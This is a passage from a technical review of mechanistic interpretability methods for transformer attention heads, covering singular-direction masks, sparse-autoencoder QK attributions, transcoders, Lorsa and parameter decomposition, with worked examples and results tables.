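Part of the reduction may come from the stopping rule. If ten equally strong signals support a head's attention and removing three lowers the attention weight below the threshold, the graph includes only those three. ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but it does not trace what caused the MLP to write it. In the circuit Gibson and colleagues found, the trace would stop at the first MLP and miss the attention head that feeds it.

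### Masking directions throughout a model

Singular directions also divide an OV circuit into terms, each of which reads one direction at the source and writes one direction to the destination. If a previous-token head writes a direction that aligns with a key direction of an induction head, the two directions form a much narrower connection than the whole K-channel between the heads.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched for important directions in all the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. They multiplied each singular value by a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to minimise

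KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ_n m_n

The first term is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The second penalises keeping directions, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. For OV and MLP matrices, which determine the content written, the experiment uses patching: it replaces whatever the mask removes with activations from a corrupted prompt. For QK terms, which determine where the head attends, it uses ablation, shrinking them towards zero.

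| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Predicting a greater number | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not applicable | 0.33 |
| Predicting "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

The masked models work with few directions, but they do not closely match the original model on every task. Exact match on the number task is only 0.33, although a different number can also be correct. A trained mask may also reproduce an output through a mechanism that the full model does not normally use, which is a general risk with subspace patches.

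Ahmad and colleagues looked more closely at name mover head 9.6. One direction separated names from actions, with average values of 3.52 for words such as "Mary" and −4.44 for words such as "went". Another had high values on names, often higher at their first mention, and a third distinguished the first token of the sequence from the rest. They based these descriptions on which tokens have high or low values along each direction, and they acknowledge that they have not established each direction's causal role in the model's behaviour.

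Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They added a vector representing a concept at one of ten token positions and asked three models which position, if any, had changed. When they removed a few leading components from the outputs of selected middle-layer heads, the models reported a position less often. The heads' effect on these reports therefore depends partly on a few components of their outputs.

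### Learned features on both sides of a score

Singular value decomposition requires directions at right angles to each other and allows at most 64 per head in GPT-2 small, but a model may represent many more concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids both limits. It is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

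Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use SAE features to explain attention scores. They write the residual streams at the destination and the source as

x_i = Σ_f a_f d_f + b + e_i

x_j = Σ_g a′_g d_g + b + e_j

Here d_f is the direction of feature f, and a_f is its activation, which is zero for most features at any one position. The vector b is a constant, and e is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting both sums into the score gives

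score_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a′_g (d_fᵀ QK d_g) + terms with b + terms with e

Each product in the double sum is a QK attribution, the amount that one query feature and one key feature together add to the score. The part in brackets depends only on the directions and the weights, and the activations scale it for a particular text. The four-term table for the induction circuit came from the same kind of expansion, but it split the residual stream by the component that wrote each part.

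If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues rank them by size. Each side of the product has three parts (features, constant and error), which gives nine groups of terms, five of which contain an error. The sum equals the score exactly only when those five are included.

The sum explains a score but not an attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for those positions too, but they have to look for the important differences by hand.

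### Why Claude attends to "Sally"

QK attributions fill a gap in an earlier Anthropic method, the attribution graph, which traces a model's prediction back through features. Each edge represents the influence of one feature on another. Researchers hold all attention weights at the values they had on the prompt so that these influences are additive. In the notation for patching, the graph covers A·ΔV, the effect of changing content under fixed attention. It omits both terms that contain ΔA, so it does not show why a head attended where it did. It also sums over heads without showing which heads carried the influence.

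Kamath and colleagues give an example in which this leaves out the main step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph had a strong edge from features at the first "Sally" to the prediction. That edge shows only that the model copied the name, which anyone could guess from the text.

They first calculated how much each head contributed to the edge, then examined the scores of the main heads. These scores depended on a general tendency to attend to names and on a key feature for the name of an aunt or uncle.

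Other heads carried the information about "Aunt" to "Sally". They attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" and activated a feature for "last token was Aunt", so they acted as previous-token heads. However, their attention scores came mainly from matching a first name on the query side with a title on the key side. Kamath and colleagues did not include positional information in this analysis, so position may also have contributed.

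The researchers intervened on the heads that contributed most to the edge, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They changed the strength of the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where those heads compute their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. With the feature removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

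Kamath and colleagues had to change so many heads partly because later heads seemed to compensate. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

A single head's attention score can also contain redundancy. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", two matches between query and key features direct attention to "Sue". One pairs "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and the other pairs aunt-or-uncle features in both. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other adds little to the score. If either match is enough to put most of the attention on "Sue", removing one would have little effect, as with two redundant heads.

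### Learning features in pairs

Training an SAE to reconstruct the residual stream does not guarantee that its features suit the explanation of attention. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to learn features from attention itself, using a method called QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's query into a list of numbers, and another does the same for its key. Only numbers at the same place in the two lists interact:

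score_ij ≈ Σ_n q_n(i) k_n(j)

Training penalises the difference between the attention pattern these scores produce and the model's own pattern. It also penalises having many features active at once.

Singular value decomposition already has this form, since each u_n interacts only with its own v_n. It is exact and needs no training, so the learned version is worthwhile only if it matches the attention pattern with far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues aimed for a normalised error of about 0.25 or less but could not find a version that reached it with few enough active features.

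In almost every version Jermyn and colleagues tried, about 1,000 features related to induction accounted for nearly all of the effect, and adding more did not help. Many of the useful features were more general than literal repetition, matching surnames, for example, or syllables beginning with C or K. They present these results as preliminary. They suspect that a single direction on each side is too restrictive and planned to try features with several dimensions instead.

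### Loose selection and literal copying

Luger and colleagues found a similar generalisation in a head that does induction on rhymes. Their tool, HeadVis, shows where a head attends across a large collection of text and lists the feature interactions in its QK and OV circuits. In one poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

The main query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. In the OV circuit, a feature for the current line break led to a feature for predicting a line break. In the induction pattern A B ... A, the two As only have to sound alike, but the head copies B exactly. Intervening on the head's whole output would not reveal that only selection had become more general.

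Other heads are harder to divide into feature pairs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one head helps select the answer to a multiple-choice question by matching "about to give an answer" with "correct answer". On sentiment classification and dialogue, the head uses different features, but it still matches something the model is about to say with content marked as relevant. The "correct answer" feature is nearly at right angles to other markers of relevance in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head performs one operation in many dimensions, though they are not fully convinced. If they are right, a list of feature pairs would describe that operation as many separate units.

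Tokens can also be a poor guide to what a head matches. Luger and colleagues studied a head that often attends from a place to something that does not belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 per cent of cases, the head attended more from the country name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

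In ordinary text, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The passage was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The match with Zambia matters, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests something else about "Ivory Coast" matters too.

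### A role and a filler

The record "preceded by lamp" at "river" raises a similar question about how finely to divide. An SAE might represent it as one feature and "preceded by seven" as another, with no stated relation between the two. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, think it unlikely that language models store every combination of a word and a position separately. They propose that a representation combines fillers, such as words, with roles, such as subject and object:

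E = W (Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The vector f stands for a filler and r for its role. The operation ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b convert the summed result into the network's coordinates.

To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to networks' internal representations, then replaced the representations with its output. This changed behaviour little in both small networks that manipulate lists and large language models. The researchers could also edit a single pairing. After they moved "clever" from the role of subject's adjective to that of object's adjective, a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were clever. The equation also worked for new combinations of word and role, such as "scientist" as a subject when the fitting data had included the word only in other roles.

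In the induction circuit, "lamp" would be the filler and "previous token" the role. For a fixed role, the equation turns every filler into a signal with the same linear map. The OV circuit of an idealised previous-token head is such a map, so the vector at "river", t(river) + OV₁ t(lamp), contains "river" in the role of current token and "lamp" in the role of previous token.

This suggests two interventions on the key at "river". Replacing OV₁ t(lamp) with OV₁ t(gate) changes the filler and keeps the role, so a final "lamp" should stop attending to "river" and a final "gate" should start. Replacing OV₁ t(lamp) with t(lamp) keeps the filler but removes the role, so the match should fail even though the key still contains the word. If the map is the right unit, the first intervention should also work for words that the researcher did not use to estimate it, which there would be no reason to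 expect from a set of unrelated features.

The evidence from McCoy and colleagues concerns whole representations, so the idea that it also applies to one signal between two heads is still a hypothesis. One reason for doubt is that the MLP in Gibson and colleagues' model may not keep the current and previous states separate. The filler may also be something other than a word, as in the poem, where it would have to be a sound.

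### Comparing the bases

| Unit | What fixes the basis | What it leaves out | Use on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular direction | The weight matrix | Nothing, unless the researcher discards terms | The direction is fixed, but how much it contributes varies |
| ACC++ signal | The weight matrix and the output of one earlier component | Signals not needed to bring attention below the threshold | Varies with name order, wording and language |
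| Pair of SAE features | Training to reconstruct activations | Terms containing reconstruction error | One head can use different pairs for similar tasks |
| Diagonalised QK feature | Training to reproduce attention patterns | The mismatch with the real pattern | Some features generalise beyond exact tokens |
| Role and filler | The researcher's choice of roles, followed by fitting | Approximation error | Extends to some combinations absent from the fitting data |

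A basis taken from the weights is exact and reproducible, but its directions may not be meaningful. Singular value decomposition always produces orthogonal directions, whether or not the model's concepts are orthogonal. If two singular values are equal, rotating their left and right singular vectors by the same angle gives an equally valid decomposition.

Franco and colleagues tested how often ACC++ signals have a describable meaning. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. By this test, 63 per cent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

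SAE features are usually easier to describe, but the error terms can hide important steps. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but they could not fully trace how the model computed it because reconstruction errors obscured the feature's inputs from other positions.

The IOI results show that a narrow unit may explain one prompt but not another. Franco and colleagues compared prompts in which the correct name comes first, as in "Mary and John ... John", with prompts in which it comes second. In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 was active in both, but the signals it received at the last position had a negative cosine similarity between the two kinds of prompt. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a feature automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first,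 the signals represented more general parallels in the sentence. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would mix two mechanisms that use the same head.

Kamath and colleagues found heads that perform the same function on different features. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some heads that respond when a statement is correct and others that respond when it is not. Weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, where they match features for numbers five apart. Intervening on the heads would therefore affect both checks, while intervening on the colour features would miss the arithmetic one.

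A description based on features can also overstate the range of inputs a unit responds to. For the head that links the two parts of a year, the attributions paired "1" with the three digits after it, suggesting a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

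## Computations spread over several heads

Dividing a head into directions does not help if the computation extends beyond the head. At each position, an attention layer adds the sum of its heads' outputs to the residual stream:

layer output_i = Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij OV^h x_j

where h runs over the heads. Later components receive only this total. If one head's output gained some vector and another's lost the same vector, nothing after the layer would change. Training therefore puts little direct pressure on a layer to give each function its own head.

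### Three rules in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) uses skip-trigrams to study computations spread over several heads. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form A ... B → C, meaning that if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C. Some English skip-trigrams share the same A. For example, a likely next word is "mind" after "keep it in", "bay" after "keep it at", and "wraps" after "keep it under".

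One head cannot implement all three rules properly. It can attend to "keep" from each of the three prepositions, but its OV circuit reads only the source position, so its output varies only in strength. Two heads together can implement all three. Suppose head 1, at full attention to "keep", adds 4 to the logit of "mind", 0 to "bay" and 3 to "wraps", while head 2 adds 0, 4 and 3. When a head does not attend to "keep", it attends to the first token and writes nothing.

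| Current word | Head 1's attention to "keep" | Head 2's attention to "keep" | mind | bay | wraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | **4** | 0 | 3 |
| at | 0 | 1 | 0 | **4** | 3 |
| under | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | **6** |

Neither head on its own favours "wraps". Ablating head 2 on the prompt "keep it under" makes the model predict "mind", and ablating head 1 makes it predict "bay". Someone studying head 1 alone would call it the "keep in mind" head and miss its part in predicting "wraps".

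The result of patching a single head depends on the corrupted prompt. With "keep it under" as the clean prompt and "keep it in" as the corrupted one, the logit of "wraps" minus that of "mind" is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Patching head 2 gives a recovery of 1, and patching head 1 gives 0 because its output is the same in both runs. If the corrupted prompt is "keep it at" and "wraps" is compared with "bay", the recovery is 1 for head 1 and 0 for head 2. If the corrupted prompt is "find it under", where both heads write nothing, and the comparison is with "mind" again, the recovery is −0.5 for head 1 and 1.5 for head 2. All three results are correct, but none of them alone shows that the rule needs both heads.

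Anthropic trained one-layer models on random sequences in which a few skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. Anthropic calls this attention superposition, by analogy with networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, and advises caution about studying a head in isolation.

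Sharing the heads leaves some error in the example. After "in", the logit of "wraps" is only 1 below that of "mind", so "wraps" still gets about 27 per cent of the probability among the three words. Scaling up all the numbers would make this error as small as desired. Two heads could also hold more than three rules. Each answer is a point whose coordinates are the two heads' contributions, here (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), and the pair of attention weights sets a direction in which one point lies furthest out. More answers fit along the same arc, with smaller gaps between them. A rule spread over two heads is therefore weak evidence that a model has run out of heads. The model may have an exact algorithm that looks scattered only because the researcher chose skip-trigrams as the units.

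Several heads together can also compute kinds of functions that a single head can't. Suppose a string of n 0s and 1s contains m 1s, and a head gives each 1 a weight 1 + c times that of each 0. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) shows that such a head can output a + b/(n + cm). This output is monotonic in m, so its sign can only separate high counts from low ones. The paper also proves that H heads together can output any polynomial in m of degree up to H, multiplied by a positive factor that doesn't affect the sign. Two heads can therefore produce an output that is positive only when m lies between two thresholds. The proof shows what heads can do jointly, but trained models may not use this ability.

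### Five attention patterns in two heads

A second toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), starts with five "true" heads, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and compresses them into two. The model learns a single table of mixing weights, which it uses to combine the five patterns into two and the five OV circuits into two. Training compares its output with that of the original five heads.

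Let m_f be the pair of mixing weights for true head f, and W_f its OV circuit. Multiplying out the output of the two mixed heads gives

output = Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) × (pattern A_f carrying content W_g)

The terms with f = g carry each true head's content along its own pattern. The other terms are interference, carrying one true head's content along another's pattern. Five vectors in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some interference remains. If the five were evenly spaced around a circle, the interference would have a strength of 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the other pairs, relative to the f = g terms.

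Interference does little harm if the unwanted terms are usually zero or affect few dimensions. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the five attention patterns formed a geometry much like that of features in superposition when their OV circuits were sparse, and tended not to when the circuits were dense. However, the experiment supplied the five patterns to the model, whereas a real head has to produce its pattern through queries, keys and a softmax. The experiment does not test whether a real head could produce such mixtures.

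### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention superposition in a real 18-layer language model. They ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, and they word their conclusions tentatively.

Their main tool is the multitoken transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates an attention layer in three steps. An encoder reads the residual stream at each source position j and computes an activation a_f(j) for every feature f. Each feature then moves to its destinations along a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, using a learned weight ℓ_fh for each head:

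z_f(i) = Σ_j (Σ_h ℓ_fh A^h_ij) a_f(j)

Finally, a decoder multiplies z_f(i) by the feature's output direction and sums the results over all features at the destination. In the "keep" example, a feature for "wraps" could have weights on both heads. The unit is a piece of content together with its route, whichever heads supply it.

Many features in the 100,000-feature transcoder had clear patterns. One attends to tokens that are out of place, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and many had nearly the same mixture of heads. Some features had a positive weight for the current token and a negative one for the previous token, which no single attention pattern can express because attention weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues do not know what these features are for.

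To test whether features need several heads, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse on inspection and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers call this a moderate update towards attention superposition.

"Moderate" seems right, because a transcoder that can mix heads has more freedom than one that cannot. Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on "river" and 0.4 on the first token, while another puts all its attention on the first token. Subtracting 0.4 times the second pattern from the first leaves only the 0.6 on "river". This mixture is simpler than the first head's own pattern and may reconstruct the layer with fewer features, even if the model never relies on the two heads together. The size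 of the gap is still informative, but it would take an intervention to show that the model uses the mixtures.

### Are selection and content coupled?

Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether a single unit should capture both where information moves and what information moves. If not, then when features are moved through the heads, those learned without regard to attention should work as well as those learned for that purpose.

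Jermyn and colleagues made two comparisons. In the first, they took ordinary SAE features, moved each through whichever head carried it most in the given text, and compared the results by eye with transcoder features, which looked somewhat cleaner. In the second, an SAE alone determined the features, and a decoder restricted to one head per feature used them. This model did slightly better than the ordinary single-head transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high, and about as well or substantially worse everywhere else. Its features were also much harder to interpret, often attending broadly or mixing unrelated meanings. They conclude that selection and content are "likely coupled", but they weren't sure these were the right comparisons and did not try moving SAE features through all heads at once.

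A researcher can set attention weights and content independently even when the two are coupled, but coupling affects what the resulting patches test. Suppose a unit attends to surnames and carries surname information. In the clean run, a surname is present and the head attends to it. In the corrupted run, an ordinary word replaces the surname and the head attends elsewhere. Patching only the clean attention pattern into the corrupted run makes the head attend to a word with no surname information. Patching only the clean values supplies surname information at a position the head ignores. Both patches may fail even though the unit matters a great deal, because nearly all of its effect is in the product term, ΔA·ΔV, which only the joint patch restores.

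A head may also move many coupled units at once. Restoring its clean attention pattern then redirects all of them, including those unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Induction is a partial exception, since the same rule for where to attend works for almost any word. In the transcoder, this appears as a cluster of features that share a mixture of heads but carry different information. Selection is a sensible unit of its own for such a cluster, because patching it changes where the whole cluster reads from, whatever word is there. When only one feature uses a pattern, the same patch changes only part of a unit. Jermyn and colleagues found that cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, though they had expected many small clusters for rules like skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. The sizes therefore have no gap that would separate behaviours whose selection can be treated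 as its own unit from those where it can't.

### Sharing across layers

The same researchers tested whether units extend over more than one layer. They chose layers 4 and 10, which have clear induction heads, and trained SAEs on the value vectors of all heads in each layer separately and in both layers together. At the same error, the joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. When the researchers clustered its features by the heads they used, they again found a power law.

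Jermyn and colleagues take this as significant evidence that representations in attention extend across layers. Part of the saving has a simpler explanation, though. Values are read linearly from the residual stream, and most of what the stream contains at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. A word's identity can therefore appear in both layers' values, and separate SAEs represent it twice while a joint SAE represents it once. Shared information in the values does not imply that heads in the two layers carry out one computation together. Testing that would require interventions on both layers.

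### When only the sum is fixed

Nobody knows the correct way to divide up a language model's computation, so it is hard to tell whether a function is spread over several heads or the unit was badly chosen. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* avoids this problem by training transformers on data for which the right computation is known in advance.

The data come from factored processes, in which several hidden factors jointly generate one sequence of tokens. A good predictor keeps an estimate of each factor and updates all of them as tokens arrive. Earlier work had shown that transformers represent these estimates separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a model was trained on five linked hidden processes, and its representations of the factors overlapped at first but occupied orthogonal subspaces by the end of training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026)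 added an intervention, showing that patching in a different estimate of one factor could steer that factor individually.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that each factor need not have its own heads. Some heads specialise in one factor, some combine to update one factor, and some contribute to several unrelated factors. The arrangement depends on the process, the number of heads and the course of training. It can vary because the target fixes only the total that the heads write into each factor's subspace.

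Suppose a model must update factor X by summing evidence from the last three tokens with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1, where the current token has weight 1. Factor Y needs weights 0.25, -0.5 and 1. Each head can scale its output by a different gain in each factor's subspace.

| | Two tokens back | Previous token | Current token | Gain for X | Gain for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1's attention | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
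| Head 2's attention | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total for X** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| **Total for Y** | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 | | |

Head 2 looks like a previous-token head, and head 1's pattern has a puzzling gap in the middle. Neither pattern resembles the weights for X or Y, yet the two heads' combined outputs give both exactly. A single head of this kind could not compute Y, because attention weights are never negative and a single gain gives every source the same sign. Ablating either head damages both X and Y.

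To recover the totals from a trained model, the same work introduces effective subspace attention, a scalar that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into a given subspace. In the simple case above, where each head only rescales a factor, the total influence of source j on destination i for factor k is

E_k(i, j) = Σ_h g_hk A^h_ij

with g_hk the gain of head h for factor k. Two trained models could have quite different attention maps and the same E. This differs from the "effective attention" of *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021), which stays within one head and removes the part of its pattern that has no effect on its output.

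If only the heads' combined output matters, repeated training runs might divide the computation among heads differently. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared models trained from different random initializations and found that heads in the middle layers varied most, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. In deeper layers, the unstable heads also mattered more to the model's function than other heads in the same layer, so the variation isn't limited to unimportant heads. These findings fit the account, although the factored processes are far simpler than language and the match may be partly coincidental.

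This suggests starting from the subspace and then asking which heads use it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) first finds subspaces that have a causal role, then measures how strongly each head's query or value weights read from them. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds important heads by patching and projects their outputs onto a shared subspace to see how much each head contributes and whether the contributions point in the same direction.

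### Induction heads that looked redundant

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) introduced the earliest learned units that cross head boundaries, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They concatenated the outputs of all heads in a layer, before W_O, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the resulting vector. Because the SAE takes all the heads' outputs as input, it can find a feature that several heads produce jointly.

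Each feature's direction d_f is also a long vector with one slice per head, so the lengths of the slices indicate which heads write it:

share of head h = ‖d_f,h‖ / Σ_k ‖d_f,k‖

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) makes the opposite choice for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It gives each head its own encoder so that training cannot entangle different heads. That makes features easy to assign to heads, but in the earlier example this method would have no feature for "wraps". It would have a separate feature for each head's output, and "wraps" would appear only in their sum.

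Kissane and colleagues examined by hand the ten features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 small, and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the 144 heads have several unrelated roles. They also found hundreds of induction features in the models they studied, each of which predicts one particular word. One feature, which predicts "board", is active on "black" when "blackboard" appeared earlier in the text. In a million tokens, it was inactive in 68 cases that fitted this pattern. They checked these cases and found that "board" was a poor prediction in all of them, often because the context favoured copying something else more strongly.

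These features bear on the old question of why models have so many induction heads when one would seem to be enough. Kissane and colleagues suspected from the features tied to different induction heads that some heads need a long match and others only a short one, and further analysis confirmed this. A short-match head responds to A B ... A, while a long-match head responds mainly when several tokens before B recur.

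The standard prefix-matching test would not reveal this difference. It repeats a whole random sequence, so nearly every repeated token follows a long match and both kinds of head score well. Ablation on the same kind of text could make either head look unnecessary, since the other also attends to the right place. On text where only one word recurs, only the short-match head could find the match. The overlap between heads on repeated sequences may partly explain why removing the top-scoring induction head had weak effects in some of the models Saldaña Ulloa tested, although that study did not separate long matches from short ones.

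### A layer rebuilt from thousands of heads

An SAE feature on the attention output shows what a layer wrote and which heads wrote it, but it has no attention pattern of its own. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole layer with a wider one, called Lorsa, whose heads are small enough to perform one function each. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement layer and found some interpretable heads, but could not get it to train well.

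A Lorsa head reads a single number from each source, averages those numbers with its attention weights, and writes the result along one direction:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j), output_i = z_i w_o

In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads, and only the 64 with the largest z produce output at a given position. Training minimises the difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's.

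Selection was harder to shrink than content. Performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer than the original 64 dimensions. Induction may be one reason, since a head that matches the current word against the recorded previous word has to distinguish many words. To avoid the drop, He and colleagues kept 64 dimensions and saved parameters by having each group of 64 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit. Because of this sharing, a single Lorsa head's selection is not an independent unit, which they list among the main limitations.

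One Lorsa head does induction for the word "you". Its queries depend mainly on the current token. Its keys depend on the token before the source, often "with", "thank" or "do", and on whether the source token is itself "you". So even in induction, where a head attends can depend on the content to be copied, and replacing the copied word would change both where the head attends and what it copies. The Lorsa head's output comes almost equally from heads 0 and 7 in layer 5 of the original model. In a separate path-patching test of general induction, head 0 had by far the largest effect, with a score of 4.00 against 0.62 for head 7. A ranking of heads by their overall importance for induction can therefore be a poor guide to which heads contribute most for a particular word.

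He et al. estimated how many original heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of each Lorsa head. It took one for about half of them, two for a quarter, and three or more for the rest. Elsewhere in the paper they put the share spread over several heads at about 25 per cent, so the exact figure is uncertain. By either estimate, many Lorsa heads fit inside one original head.

Smaller heads, such as Lorsa heads, are not always complete units for intervention. When Llama-3.1-8B computes "36 + 62 =", three Lorsa heads supply the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Because no single head represents 36, an intervention to replace it would have to change the heads as a group.

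Connections between layers are also hard to find with Lorsa. He et al. traced an induction circuit through a two-layer model rebuilt from Lorsa heads and similar replacements for the MLPs, but in early attempts on larger models they found no Lorsa heads joined through queries or keys, the connection induction depends on. Most Lorsa heads were never active, and the reconstruction error was generally higher than that of an SAE on the same layer, though the SAE has the easier task of reproducing the vector it receives.

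### Testing a shared unit in the original model

Jermyn and colleagues judged multitoken transcoders and the two-layer value SAEs by reconstruction error, the number of active features and inspection. Those measures show that a description is compact, but they don't test whether the model's behaviour would change under intervention as the description predicts.

Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with their SAE's reconstruction while the model ran. In GPT-2 small, this recovered between 76 and 99 per cent of the loss increase caused by setting the layer's output to zero. This measure is generous because zeroing a layer greatly increases the loss. If zeroing raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, a recovery of 80 per cent would still leave a loss of 3.1. Replacing a whole layer also tests all its features together, but Kissane and colleagues report more specific causal evidence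 for features in the IOI circuit.

He et al. ablated the output of one Lorsa head at a time, letting the effect pass through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other attention heads. They found Lorsa heads for known behaviours such as induction and copying names. The ablation tests whether a Lorsa head's output affects the prediction, but it cannot confirm that the original heads select their sources in the same way, because the original model has no QK circuit corresponding to that Lorsa head.

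Transcoder features would allow a more precise test because their weights give numerical predictions about the original heads. If a feature has weights of 0.6 and 0.5 on two heads, removing the first head's attention to source j should lower z_f(i) by 0.6 A¹_ij a_f(j), and removing the second's should lower it by 0.5 A²_ij a_f(j). A researcher could make each change alone and then both together, and compare the predicted drop with the change in the layer's output. These edits would also disturb every other feature that uses those heads, so the comparison has to separate this feature's output from theirs.

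A remaining difficulty is that the proposed units cut across heads, which are the model's own parts. Researchers can also look for units in the weight matrices, without assuming that heads are the right boundaries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that most of the learned pieces of the query and key matrices span every head in the layer.

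## Components learned from the weight matrices

In parameter decomposition, researchers split each weight matrix into simple pieces and test which pieces the model needs on a given input.

### Pieces that can be removed in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, so that W x ≈ Σ_c u_c (v_c · x)

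Each subcomponent reads how much of direction v_c is in the input and writes that amount along direction u_c. An activation direction, such as an SAE feature, describes what a vector contains, and many parts of the model may read it. Removing a subcomponent changes how one matrix responds to a direction without changing how other parts of the model read that direction.

Singular value decomposition also gives rank-one pieces, but never more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their parameter decomposition method on a toy model that compresses five inputs, few of which are present at once, into two dimensions. Its 2×5 matrix has at most two singular directions, each generally a mixture of the inputs. Parameter decomposition found five subcomponents, one for each input, and their directions matched the true columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000.

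What picks out these five is a test of which pieces the model needs. A small auxiliary network, trained alongside the subcomponents, gives each one a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 on every input. A mask then scales the subcomponent by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 may be kept, removed or scaled to anything in between, and the model's output should stay the same whatever happens to it and to the others like it.

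*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the company Goodfire, extends the method to a small language model. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence between original and masked outputs, with random r | The output survives typical removals |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same, with r chosen to do the most damage | The output survives harmful removals |
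| Importance | Average over positions of Σ_c g_c^p | Few subcomponents are needed at each position |
| Frequency | Average over positions of Σ_c g_c^p log₂(1 + F_c) | Each subcomponent is needed on few inputs |
| Remainder | Squared size of W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

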